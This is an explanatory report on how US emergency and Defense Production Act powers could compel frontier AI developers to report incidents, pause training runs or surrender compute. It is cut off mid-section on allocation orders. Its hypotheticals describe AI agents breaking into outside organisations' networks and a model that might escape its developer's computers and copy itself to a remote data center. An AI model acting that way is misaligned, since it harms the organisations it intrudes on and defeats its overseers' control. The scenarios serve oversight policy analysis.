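# Emergency Government Powers to Require AI Incident Reporting and Control the Use of Compute

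## What an emergency declaration does, and what could be demanded of AI developers

Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government may use only in a crisis, or may use more freely in one. In the United States they belong mostly to the president, and nearly all of them come from statutes that Congress passed before the crisis began. Presidents have invoked them to deal with steel strikes, epidemics and weaknesses in the electricity grid. A newer possible use is for artificial intelligence (AI), where they would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of the leading ones are American.

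In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to launch major cyberattacks were months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had examined how such a crisis might reach the federal government. In one scenario, a developer uses a new model to automate its own research. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to break out of the company's secure computers and copy itself to a remote data center. The company continues because it fears a less careful rival, and worried employees do not know whom in government to tell. In the other scenarios, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Wasil and colleagues recommended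 a staffed hotline, regular drills, and agreed triggers for response plans.

None of those preparations obliges a company to do anything. The June 2, 2026 federal executive order on frontier models also sets up a voluntary framework and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). An official who wants to compel a developer needs another source of legal authority.

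### Three kinds of duty

The law an official needs depends on what the official wants from the developer. An incident-reporting duty requires the developer to tell a government body about an incident within a set time. An incident here is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm or escapes its operator's control, or in which someone steals or tampers with the system. The developer has to provide information and spend some staff time on reporting, but it can carry on with its business.

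A duty to take a safety measure goes further, because it changes how the developer runs its systems. The government might order the developer to disconnect a model from the internet, repair a flaw, tighten security around the weights, or retest a model before more people use it.

The remaining kind concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips in data centers supply it, and many developers rent part of theirs from cloud providers. A compute-use obligation can take several forms:

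- disclose: tell the government how many chips a company has and what they are doing;
- reserve: hold some capacity ready in case the government needs it;
- redirect: move chips from the company's work to work that the government chooses;
- cap: keep a training run, or a customer's use, below a set amount;
- stop: end a use of compute, or suspend it.

The categories partly overlap. An order to pause a training run is meant as a safety measure, but it forbids a use of compute, so a lawyer defending it would have to show that the government has power over that use. Disclosure of compute looks much more like incident reporting, and a power to gather information may cover both. A power to buy chips ahead of other customers does not obviously include a power to order a company to switch off its own chips.

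Suppose a US frontier developer discovers that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) have broken into the networks of several outside organisations. The developer is also training a new model, in a run of 10^27 operations (single arithmetic steps), and its engineers cannot rule out that this model will do the same, more skilfully. The chips are in American data centres, some owned by the developer and some by a cloud provider, and nobody has found a sign of foreign involvement. The government wants a report within 24 hours, a pause in the run, and 20,000 chips for defensive work, such as finding and repairing the software flaws the agents exploited.

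If the run uses 100,000 chips and each sustains roughly 10^15 operations a second, the cluster performs 10^20 operations a second and finishes the run in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the government borrowed 20,000 of those chips from the start, the run would take about 145 days. During a pause, the government could borrow the chips without delaying the run any further, since they would not be training the model. Once the run resumed, it would be slower until the chips were returned.

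### What a declaration switches on

Declaring an emergency would not by itself allow the president to order all three things. *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, 2020), a survey for Congress's research service, explains that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, contains no general emergency power. The president generally has to rely on powers granted by Congress. Over the decades, Congress has passed many statutes granting powers that become available only when a national emergency is declared.

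Elsea and colleagues counted 117 sections of the US Code of this kind in July 2020. A list by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy organisation, has about 150 powers, many of which no president has ever used, according to the radio station WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. The totals differ because the compilers used different criteria. The powers are specific and varied. With a declaration in force, a president can release materials from the National Defense Stockpile, amend defense contracts without following the usual rules, or suspend the law on chemical weapons disposal.

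President Trump's declaration of a "national energy emergency" on January 20, 2025 shows how emergency declarations work. An energy-industry executive who approved of it wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025) that it suspended no laws but activated powers Congress had already delegated. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, agrees on that point but considers the declaration an abuse, since the administration was blocking wind power while complaining of too little energy. Among other powers, the declaration unlocked a waiver in the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and gather information from it for national defense. The waiver removes limits on federal investment in domestic industry, and its only condition is that a national emergency exists. Diamond counts nearly 100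 emergency provisions that, like this one, have no meaningful test beyond the declaration itself.

A declaration does not suspend the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* notes that the only provision the Constitution allows to be suspended in an emergency is habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. It adds that people can take disputes over emergency powers to court. Judges have often declined to decide whether an emergency is real, but they are much more willing to decide whether the statute the president relied on permits what he did.

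### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

The U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which legislators meant as a restraint on presidents, sets the procedure for national emergencies. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), a recent order on foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid, shows how the steps fit together.

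The president begins by declaring the emergency. The Act does not define an emergency, and no other official or body has to agree. He must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Restrictions need not wait for publication. President Trump signed the grid order on August 26, 2026 for publication on August 31, and its prohibitions apply to transactions that began after the date of signature.

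Section 301 of the Act also bars officials from using an emergency power until the president has specified, in the declaration or in later orders, the provision of law that he or they will act under. An emergency declaration over runaway AI agents would therefore activate no powers until he named a statute. The March 2020 declaration on COVID-19 named a single provision, on waiving rules in health programs. Orders over the following weeks added powers to call up military reservists and to postpone certain import payments.

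Each named statute has its own conditions. The grid order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president control transactions with a foreign element in a declared emergency. The president therefore had to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source wholly or substantially outside the United States, and the order contains that finding almost word for word. The order delegates the work to the secretary of energy, who must consult other departments and publish any rules needed within 120 days. After weighing the effect on reliability, the secretary may require owners to identify, isolate, monitor, disconnect or replace equipment already installed. An order about data centers could follow much of this pattern, but it could not rely on IEEPA for a danger that began inside the United States.

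While the emergency lasts, the president and the agencies must keep a file of their significant orders and rules and send them promptly to Congress. The president must also report to Congress on the spending caused by the emergency in each six-month period.

An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Presidents now routinely renew emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The first on the list, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, is still in force, and President Trump last renewed it in November 2025.

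Congress can end an emergency sooner, and the Act sets short deadlines for doing so. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution of termination, and the chamber then has three more to vote. The same limits then apply in the other chamber, though either chamber can vote to depart from them. The Act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes of this sort were unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency over the president's objection therefore takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Act also directs each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on termination. Elsea and colleagues found that Congress had never met to do so under that deadline before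 2019.

Penalties already incurred and pending proceedings survive the end of an emergency. A developer that ignored a valid reporting order could therefore still face a penalty after the emergency expired.

### Disaster and public health declarations

Federal law has two other well-known kinds of emergency declaration, and all three can be in effect at once, according to *Federal emergency authorities*, a guide from MACPAC, a body that advises Congress on Medicaid. This happened in 2020. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31, and on March 13 the president declared both a national emergency and an emergency under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law.

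The Stafford Act provides federal help to places that need it. Unlike a national emergency, a Stafford emergency is defined in statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19*. It exists whenever, in the president's judgment, states and localities need federal assistance to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. Usually a governor or the head of a tribal government asks for the declaration. The president can act without a request only where the primary responsibility is federal, which is rare. Good Authority's *Trump declared two different kinds of emergencies for covid-19* gives the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attack on the Pentagon in 2001 as examples. Of the 380 emergency declarations between 1974 and 2016, 223 were for winter storms or hurricanes. Declaring a "major disaster" makes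 a partly different set of powers available and always requires a request. The definition of a major disaster covers natural catastrophes and any fire, flood or explosion. An explosion at a chemical plant that AI agents had tampered with could therefore qualify, but a break-in to a computer network that caused no physical damage probably could not.

Most of the powers that follow from an emergency declaration are the kind one would expect after a hurricane, such as farm loans, mortgage insurance and calling reservists to active duty. They would help a city whose water system had failed after a cyberattack, but they give the government very little power over the developer whose AI agents caused the failure.

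Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary, rather than the president, determine that a public health emergency exists and take "such action as may be appropriate" in response. It could matter if someone used a model to make a pathogen, as in the biological scenario of Wasil and colleagues, but it is not suited to intrusions into computer networks.

### The steel seizure case

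The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on what a president can do when there is a declared emergency and a pressing need but no statute authorizes action.

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union failed to reach a new contract with the steel companies and called a nationwide strike to start just after midnight on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents were to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman's order cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, the fighting in Korea, and the need for steel in nearly all weapons. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30,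 and an appeals court put that ruling on hold the same day. On June 2, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. The government did not rely on a statute. Two laws did allow seizures, one of them the DPA as it then stood, but the government conceded that it had not met their conditions and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered a power to seize plants in labor disputes and rejected it. Black found no power to issue the order in the Constitution either. The president's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property to keep production going, and his duty to execute the laws did not allow him to make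 them. In Black's view, Truman's order acted as a statute would, because it set the president's own policy and told an official to carry it out.

Later lawyers have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done. A president has the most power when he acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, and anyone who challenges him then carries a heavy burden. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in "a zone of twilight", and the outcome probably depends more on events than on abstract theory. A president has the least power when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus those of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had provided for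 seizures in other ways and Truman had used none of them.

Jackson accepted emergency powers granted by Congress but refused to accept a power that came from the emergency itself. He observed that Congress could grant such powers easily and safely, that they could "lie dormant in normal times", and that the attorney general had counted 99 of them in 1939. He thought the framers of the Constitution probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies."

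The case leaves a president more room to act in an emergency than its result suggests. Justice Burton, in the majority, noted that the country was not facing an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and left open what powers a president might have if it were. Justice Clark, who also voted against Truman, thought the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave emergency unless Congress has laid down a procedure for handling it. Congress had done so in a 1948 law that allowed the government to place compulsory orders for defense goods and seize the plant of a producer who failed to fill one, and Truman's officials had made no effort to comply with it. Chief Justice Vinson replied in dissent that Congress had voted for a vast rearmament program that could not go ahead without steel, so Truman was carrying out Congress's will.

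The same argument would arise if a president ordered a training run to stop on his own authority. His lawyers would point out that Congress had never legislated on pausing a training run, and that agents already inside other people's networks are closer to the threatened attack Burton mentioned than a wage dispute is. The developer would answer that Congress has legislated at length on how presidents may direct private industry, and that the president had bypassed those laws just as Truman did. The developer's argument looks stronger if an existing statute would have met the need with a little more trouble, because Truman lost despite arguing that a statutory procedure was too slow.

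### Which powers need a declaration

In practice, the government therefore has to find a statute and satisfy its conditions, which for some of the most useful statutes do not include a declaration of emergency. The DPA is the main example. President Trump invoked it for medical supplies on March 18, 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency. But Elsea and colleagues state that its powers do not depend on a declaration, although a declaration lifts some limits on its funding provisions.

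The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed possible sources of government power over AI and ranked the DPA, export controls, IEEPA and funding conditions among the most promising. The table lists the conditions for using each of these powers and a few others. A rated order is a contract that a supplier must accept and fill ahead of its other customers. Allocation is a government decision on how to divide a scarce material, service or facility among users. A funding condition is a duty that a company or state accepts in return for a government contract, grant or payment.

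| Power | Possible use | Emergency declaration needed? | Other finding or condition | Foreign source of danger needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | Demand information from companies | No | The information is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the DPA | No |
| DPA, Title I (rated orders and allocation) | Obtain chips or computing time ahead of other customers | No | The action is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | No |
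| DPA, Title III | Pay for new industrial capacity | No, but a declaration lifts several limits | Presidential findings on need and cost | No |
| IEEPA | Block or regulate transactions with a foreign element | Yes | An unusual and extraordinary threat | Yes, wholly or in substantial part |
| Export controls | Require a license before chips, software or know-how reach foreigners | No | The rules cover the item, the recipient or the use | No, but the recipient or destination must be foreign |
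| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Control or close radio stations and certain devices | Yes, by presidential proclamation | War, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency | No |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Direct the supply of electricity | No | War, or the energy secretary's finding of an electricity emergency | No |
| Funding conditions | Make reporting or safety measures a term of payment | No | Legal authority for the condition, and a recipient who accepts it | No |
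| Agency rules and emergency orders | Depends on the agency | Usually not | Whatever the agency's own statute requires | Usually not |

IEEPA looks like a poor fit for the developer whose agents have escaped, because the danger began in an American company's data center. That would change if investigators found that a foreign government had stolen the model and set the agents loose. The demand for the 20,000 chips seems to fall under Title I, which covers the supply of goods and services to the government. The pause is the hardest of the three demands to match to a legal power, because no row in the table plainly describes an order to stop a lawful computation on a company's own machines. The report is the easiest, because section 705 requires neither a declaration nor a foreign culprit, and the government could send its demand the same afternoon.

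## Requiring reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes ranging from building missiles to speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Four of the seven original titles, which covered matters such as requisitioning property and controlling wages and prices, lapsed by the summer of 1953. Titles I, III and VII are still in force. Title I covers rated orders and allocation. Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to help companies expand their capacity. Title VII contains the act's definitions and general provisions, including section 705, which gives the government the power to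 demand information.

Section 705 and most other provisions of the Defense Production Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again.

### What counts as national defense

The government can use Title I only for "the national defense" and section 705 only to administer the act, so the reach of both powers depends on how broadly the act defines "national defense". The U.S. Congress's *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as amended, defines the term as programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign nations and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

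Much of the definition's breadth is recent. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress rewrote it in 1992, then added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003.

For the developer whose agents have broken into other organisations' networks, the 2003 addition matters most. Under the act, critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. If the agents entered the network of a power company or a large hospital group, the government's response would clearly fit the definition. If they entered only a retail chain's network, a government lawyer would have to argue that the same agents could reach critical infrastructure next. The term "homeland security" offers limited support, since the act's examples all concern terrorism. However, guidance from the federal committee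 that coordinates use of the DPA lists cyberattacks among the events that justify the Title I powers, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from "any person". The act defines a person to include companies, individuals, and state and local governments. Officials could therefore question the developer, its cloud provider, one of its engineers, or an organisation that the agents broke into. An executive order has delegated the power to the Department of Commerce, which mostly exercises it through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

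The government may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which appears to include a simple letter. It can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The record-keeping power would be valuable early in an AI incident because it could stop a developer from deleting logs of what its agents did.

Three conditions limit the power:

- The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to the enforcement or administration of the act. Since 2003 the section has stated that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.
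- A competent official must have defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry beforehand.
- The government must have made sure that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate and authoritative data.

An official acting quickly could miss the last condition. If the developer has already sent a full account to another agency, a second demand for the same facts is open to challenge, so the official needs to ask other agencies what they have first and record their answers.

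If a company refuses a subpoena, the government must ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the company can be held in contempt only if it then disobeys that order. Section 706 also lets the government seek an injunction, without posting a bond, against anyone who has violated the act or is about to. Willful refusal is also a crime under section 705, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised that fine, from $1,000, in 1992. A general sentencing statute raises the maximum to $200,000 for a company convicted of an offense of this grade, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. The risk of prison for an executive, or of escalating fines for contempt, would be a stronger deterrent.

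If a company requests confidential treatment for information it provides, the government may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully leaks the information faces the same penalties as a company that willfully refuses to provide it. In an emergency, a developer might request confidentiality for a report describing the software flaws its agents exploited. The government would want to warn other organisations with the same flaws, but to be safe it should obtain the presidential determination first.

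Witnesses under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of their testimony. Section 705 once gave immunity from prosecution to people compelled to testify despite their privilege against self-incrimination, but Congress removed that provision in 1970. An engineer who fears prosecution over the intrusions could therefore refuse to answer some questions unless prosecutors arranged immunity under another law.

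Section 707 protects anyone who follows a rule or order under the DPA from liability for damages or penalties for acts that result from complying, even if a court later holds the rule or order invalid. The cloud provider, for instance, could hand over records of the developer's computing jobs with little fear of being sued for breach of contract.

### Surveys, the normal use

Commerce has mostly used section 705 for surveys that assess defense-related industries. On November 16, 2026, the Pentagon and BIS launched a survey on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, which they will send to roughly 500 manufacturers. They want to learn why qualifying printed parts for military use is so expensive and slow, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The questions cover capital spending, how heavily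 companies use their machines, supplies of metal powder and other feedstock, and software. The government will use the answers to set procurement policy, develop common standards and choose investments.

*The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, a trade press commentary, predicts that the companies will answer, some of them nervously, because they depend on the Pentagon for business. That dependence probably explains compliance with these surveys better than the $10,000 fine does. The same explanation would apply to a frontier developer with large government contracts, but less well to one without them.

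BIS has surveyed technology companies before. It finished an assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology in February 2022. But it last assessed the American AI sector in 1994, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden put section 705 to a new use in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, powerful general-purpose models. These companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on their training runs and the security around them, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.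 The order cited the DPA without naming a section, but its language and Commerce's later statements point to section 705.

The order set reporting thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own technical definitions. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They also covered any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second whose machines were in one data center and connected by fast networking.

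The thresholds for general models and clusters fit together. A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that maximum, the same reportable cluster would take about 29 days to train a reportable model. It would pass the far lower biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

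In the running example, the developer's planned run of 10^27 operations is ten times the threshold, so the developer would have had to report while it was still preparing the run. The cluster rule was easier to avoid. If the 100,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations a second at 40% use, each has a theoretical maximum of 2.5 × 10^15. A single site with all of them would reach 2.5 × 10^20 operations a second and be reportable. But if the developer and its cloud provider spread the chips evenly over four sites, each site would reach only 6.25 × 10^19, and none would be reportable as a cluster.

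Commerce had begun making demands by January 29, 2024, according to its social media posts, and said it was asking especially for safety test results. It did not publish the demands. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to formalize the system. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the companies would have had 30 days to answer.

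The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The revocation withdrew the president's instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705, so a later president could give a similar instruction.

### The dispute over legality

No court ruled on the reporting rules before they ended, but the arguments about them are still the best guide to how a developer would challenge a new demand in court.

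Critics, including the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, contended that the DPA exists to increase production and that Biden was using it to regulate. Others added that AI did not amount to a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both arguments legally dubious. The emergency argument fails fairly clearly, because the section does not require an emergency. The production argument is stronger, but it applies better to an order to stop training than to a request for information, since a company can answer a questionnaire and go on producing as before.

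Mercatus also argued that standing reports go beyond a survey, an objection that is harder to dismiss. Past surveys covered an industry at one point in time, whereas Executive Order 14110 required specified kinds of companies to report indefinitely. The Institute for Law & AI calls this historically unusual and sees potential executive overreach. It notes that when Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys as an inappropriate intrusion into the lives of business owners.

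The statute gives the government a reasonable answer. Section 705 allows it to "require such reports and the keeping of such records". It can do this by regulation, and regulations normally apply to the future. When Congress added the sentence on industry studies, eleven years after Bush's complaint, it wrote that the power "includes" such studies, so the power presumably covers more than studies.

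That answer establishes that the government can ask for repeated reports, but it leaves open whether these reports helped to administer the DPA. I expect a court would spend most of its time on that question.

In the proposed rule, Commerce argued that the government had to know whether these models were secure and reliable because the armed forces and their suppliers would come to rely on them. This is plausible for a model that the Pentagon is buying or is likely to buy. It is less convincing for tests of whether a consumer chatbot would help someone make a pathogen, because those results bear more on public safety than on military supply. However, the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and emergency preparedness, and the phrase "in his discretion" invites judges to defer to the president. The government would probably have had the stronger argument, though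 by a smaller margin than the broad wording suggests.

### Whether section 705 reaches incidents

Section 705 does not mention incidents, and Executive Order 14110 did not name them among the subjects it listed. Quarterly reporting would also have been far too slow for incidents. A developer whose agents broke into a hospital network in the first week of a quarter might not have had to tell BIS anything for three months.

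An official who wants an incident report within 24 hours can justify the request under the Defense Production Act in two ways. The first is to make it part of an industry study that asks all frontier developers about their recent incidents and security. This stays close to past practice, but such surveys are more useful for shaping next year's policy than for responding to AI agents currently operating outside human control.

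The other link is to a decision under Title I. To decide whether to place a rated order for the 20,000 chips, the government has to know how many chips the developer has, what they are being used for, which networks the agents have entered and what flaws they used. The report then directly helps the government administer the act. Before sending the demand, an official should write down the Title I decision they are considering, because section 705 requires a defined purpose and the developer may otherwise call the chips a pretext.

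The demands in the example vary in how well they fit:

| What the government wants | Link to the DPA | How strong the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Number, location and current use of the developer's chips | Deciding whether to place a rated order for 20,000 of them | Strong |
| Networks entered and flaws exploited | Protecting critical infrastructure, and deciding how much defensive computing to buy | Strong if a victim runs critical infrastructure, weaker otherwise |
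| Preservation of the agents' logs | The power to require record-keeping in support of the demands above | As strong as those demands |
| Safety tests of the model now in training | The security and reliability of a model that defense users may adopt | Arguable |
| Notice of every future incident | A standing report, with no particular Title I decision in view | Arguable, and without a court ruling |
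| A pause in the training run | None in section 705, which covers only information | None |

A single subpoena after a known incident is easier to defend legally than a standing duty to report. But the government can issue one only after it learns of the incident, so a developer that keeps quiet will never receive it. Only a regulation that applies in advance would solve this problem. Such a regulation would be easier to defend if Commerce limited it to incidents that threaten critical infrastructure or models in defense use, and explained which decisions under the act the reports would inform.

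Section 705 is also slow to enforce. It sets no minimum notice, so the government could in principle demand a report within 24 hours. But if the developer refuses, the government has to go to a district court, and even an urgent application may take several days. A short deadline is therefore useful mainly for a company that intends to obey the law but wants a clear instruction, or legal cover, before it discloses information.

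### The expiry date and the bill to renew the act

Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), but sometimes late. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, including during the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025. Congress ended the second lapse by extending the act to January 30, 2026. In December 2025 it extended the act again, to September 30, 2026, through the annual defense authorization act, according to the CRS report *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

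The current extension is part of a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on September 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the law, *Division A*, says it extends the DPA for as long as the stopgap lasts, until December 11 at the latest.

As of December 5, Congress had not enacted a further extension. Lawmakers had no agreed plan when they returned on November 30, though the White House had suggested a new stopgap that could run to March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Representative Joe Courtney said on December 5 that negotiators would probably extend the funding into March, as Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reported. If Congress only changes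 the date in the existing law, the DPA will probably continue along with the funding. If Congress writes a new law, it will have to include the DPA for the act to continue.

If the act lapsed, it would be unclear whether section 705 still applied. The section gives the president its powers while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the sunset clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, ends all of Title VII except three sections, and section 705 is not one of them. The government could argue that Congress would not have written a two-year extension into section 705 for no purpose. A developer would reply that Congress knew how to exempt a section from the sunset and did not exempt this one. If agents were loose in other people's networks, an official who had the choice should send a 24-hour demand before the expiry date, so that it would not depend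 on how this dispute was resolved.

Section 708, on voluntary agreements, is one of the sections that survive a lapse. It gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a plan that the president has approved. Frontier developers could use such an agreement to share details of incidents with one another, but the government cannot use section 708 to force them to join. The official in charge must normally consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies. The president can waive that step if an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure and the agreement is necessary for national defense.

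A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, 2026. No companion bill had appeared in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service says the bill would also allow the president to invoke Title I only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) applies this condition only to section 101(b), which concerns control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. It would limit such control to a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. Under this wording, a single rated order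 for 20,000 chips would not seem to need a declaration, while rationing chips across the whole industry would.

The president can now use Title I where he considers it "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". The government would then have to show that it needed the developer's chips, perhaps by explaining why it could not rent enough computing power elsewhere. The change would also make it somewhat harder to justify demanding incident reports under section 705, because the best argument for demanding one links it to a Title I decision. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000, which would still be small for a frontier developer that could earn that much in minutes.

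## Directing the use of compute through priority orders and allocation

Section 101 of the DPA, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, contains both of the president's Title I powers, which are to place rated orders (the priorities power) and to allocate (the allocation power). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that federal agencies regularly use the priorities power, including for software and IT services. They have hardly used the allocation power, so an order for compute is much easier to defend if it needs only the priorities power.

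### How a rated order works

The president must consider the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and find the supplier capable of performing it. The statute excludes contracts of employment, so the government could order computing time from a developer but could not force its engineers to work for the government.

Officials exercise these powers for the president under a 2012 executive order. The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security determines in writing that a program deserves support. The Department of Commerce runs the system for "industrial resources", meaning anything not assigned to another department. Its rules, the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations, list the approved programs. Commerce has already authorized the Department of Homeland Security to place orders for one of them, critical infrastructure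 protection and restoration (symbol N7). Homeland Security could therefore order defensive computing after the agents' intrusions without setting up a new program. It should still ask Commerce to confirm the rating, because the regulation lists some computers as an example of items that contractors cannot normally rate.

Each rated order is marked DO or DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. If a cloud provider had already accepted a DO order from the Air Force for certain chips, a second DO order for those chips could not displace it, but a DX order could.

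The order must give a delivery date, and "immediately" does not count as one. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, which is too slow for an emergency. But if the order is for emergency preparedness, the buyer can set a response deadline as short as six hours when the hazard has occurred, or 12 hours when it is imminent. Hazards include emergencies resulting from "an accidental or man-caused event", so the six-hour deadline should be available once AI agents have broken into critical networks.

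A supplier that cannot deliver by the required date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage. Commitments to unrated customers are not an excuse. The supplier may also reject an order, if it treats all customers alike, when:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it keeps the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

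Under the last exception, a frontier developer that trains on its own chips and never rents them out could refuse an order for them. A cloud provider could not use this exception because its business is renting out chips, so the government should send its order there. A provider that also trains models could not favor its own AI division, because the rules cover deliveries between divisions of the same company. Commerce can override any of these grounds for refusal. If it did, the developer would have to argue from the statute, which contains no exception for a company's own equipment.

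The government has to pay for what it orders. The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. The buyer may not order more than it needs or ask for delivery sooner than it needs it.

Customers displaced by a priority order generally cannot recover damages from the supplier, because section 707 protects acts that result from complying with an order. However, the supplier has to reschedule other work only if it cannot otherwise meet the order's delivery date. A cloud provider that displaced a customer while it had idle chips would have a weaker defense, so providers have reason to record why each displacement was necessary.

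Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, willfully disobeying an order carries the same maximum fine and prison term as willfully refusing a section 705 demand. A company that considers an order unusually harsh can ask Commerce for an exception, but it must comply while it waits. Commerce has 25 working days, or about five weeks, to respond, so a 30-day order could end before Commerce answers.

### How allocation works

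The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* provides for three types of order:

- a set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity in anticipation of rated orders;
- a directive requires a company to do something or refrain from it, such as stopping production of an item or diverting a facility to another purpose;
- an allotment sets the maximum quantity of something that may go to a specific use.

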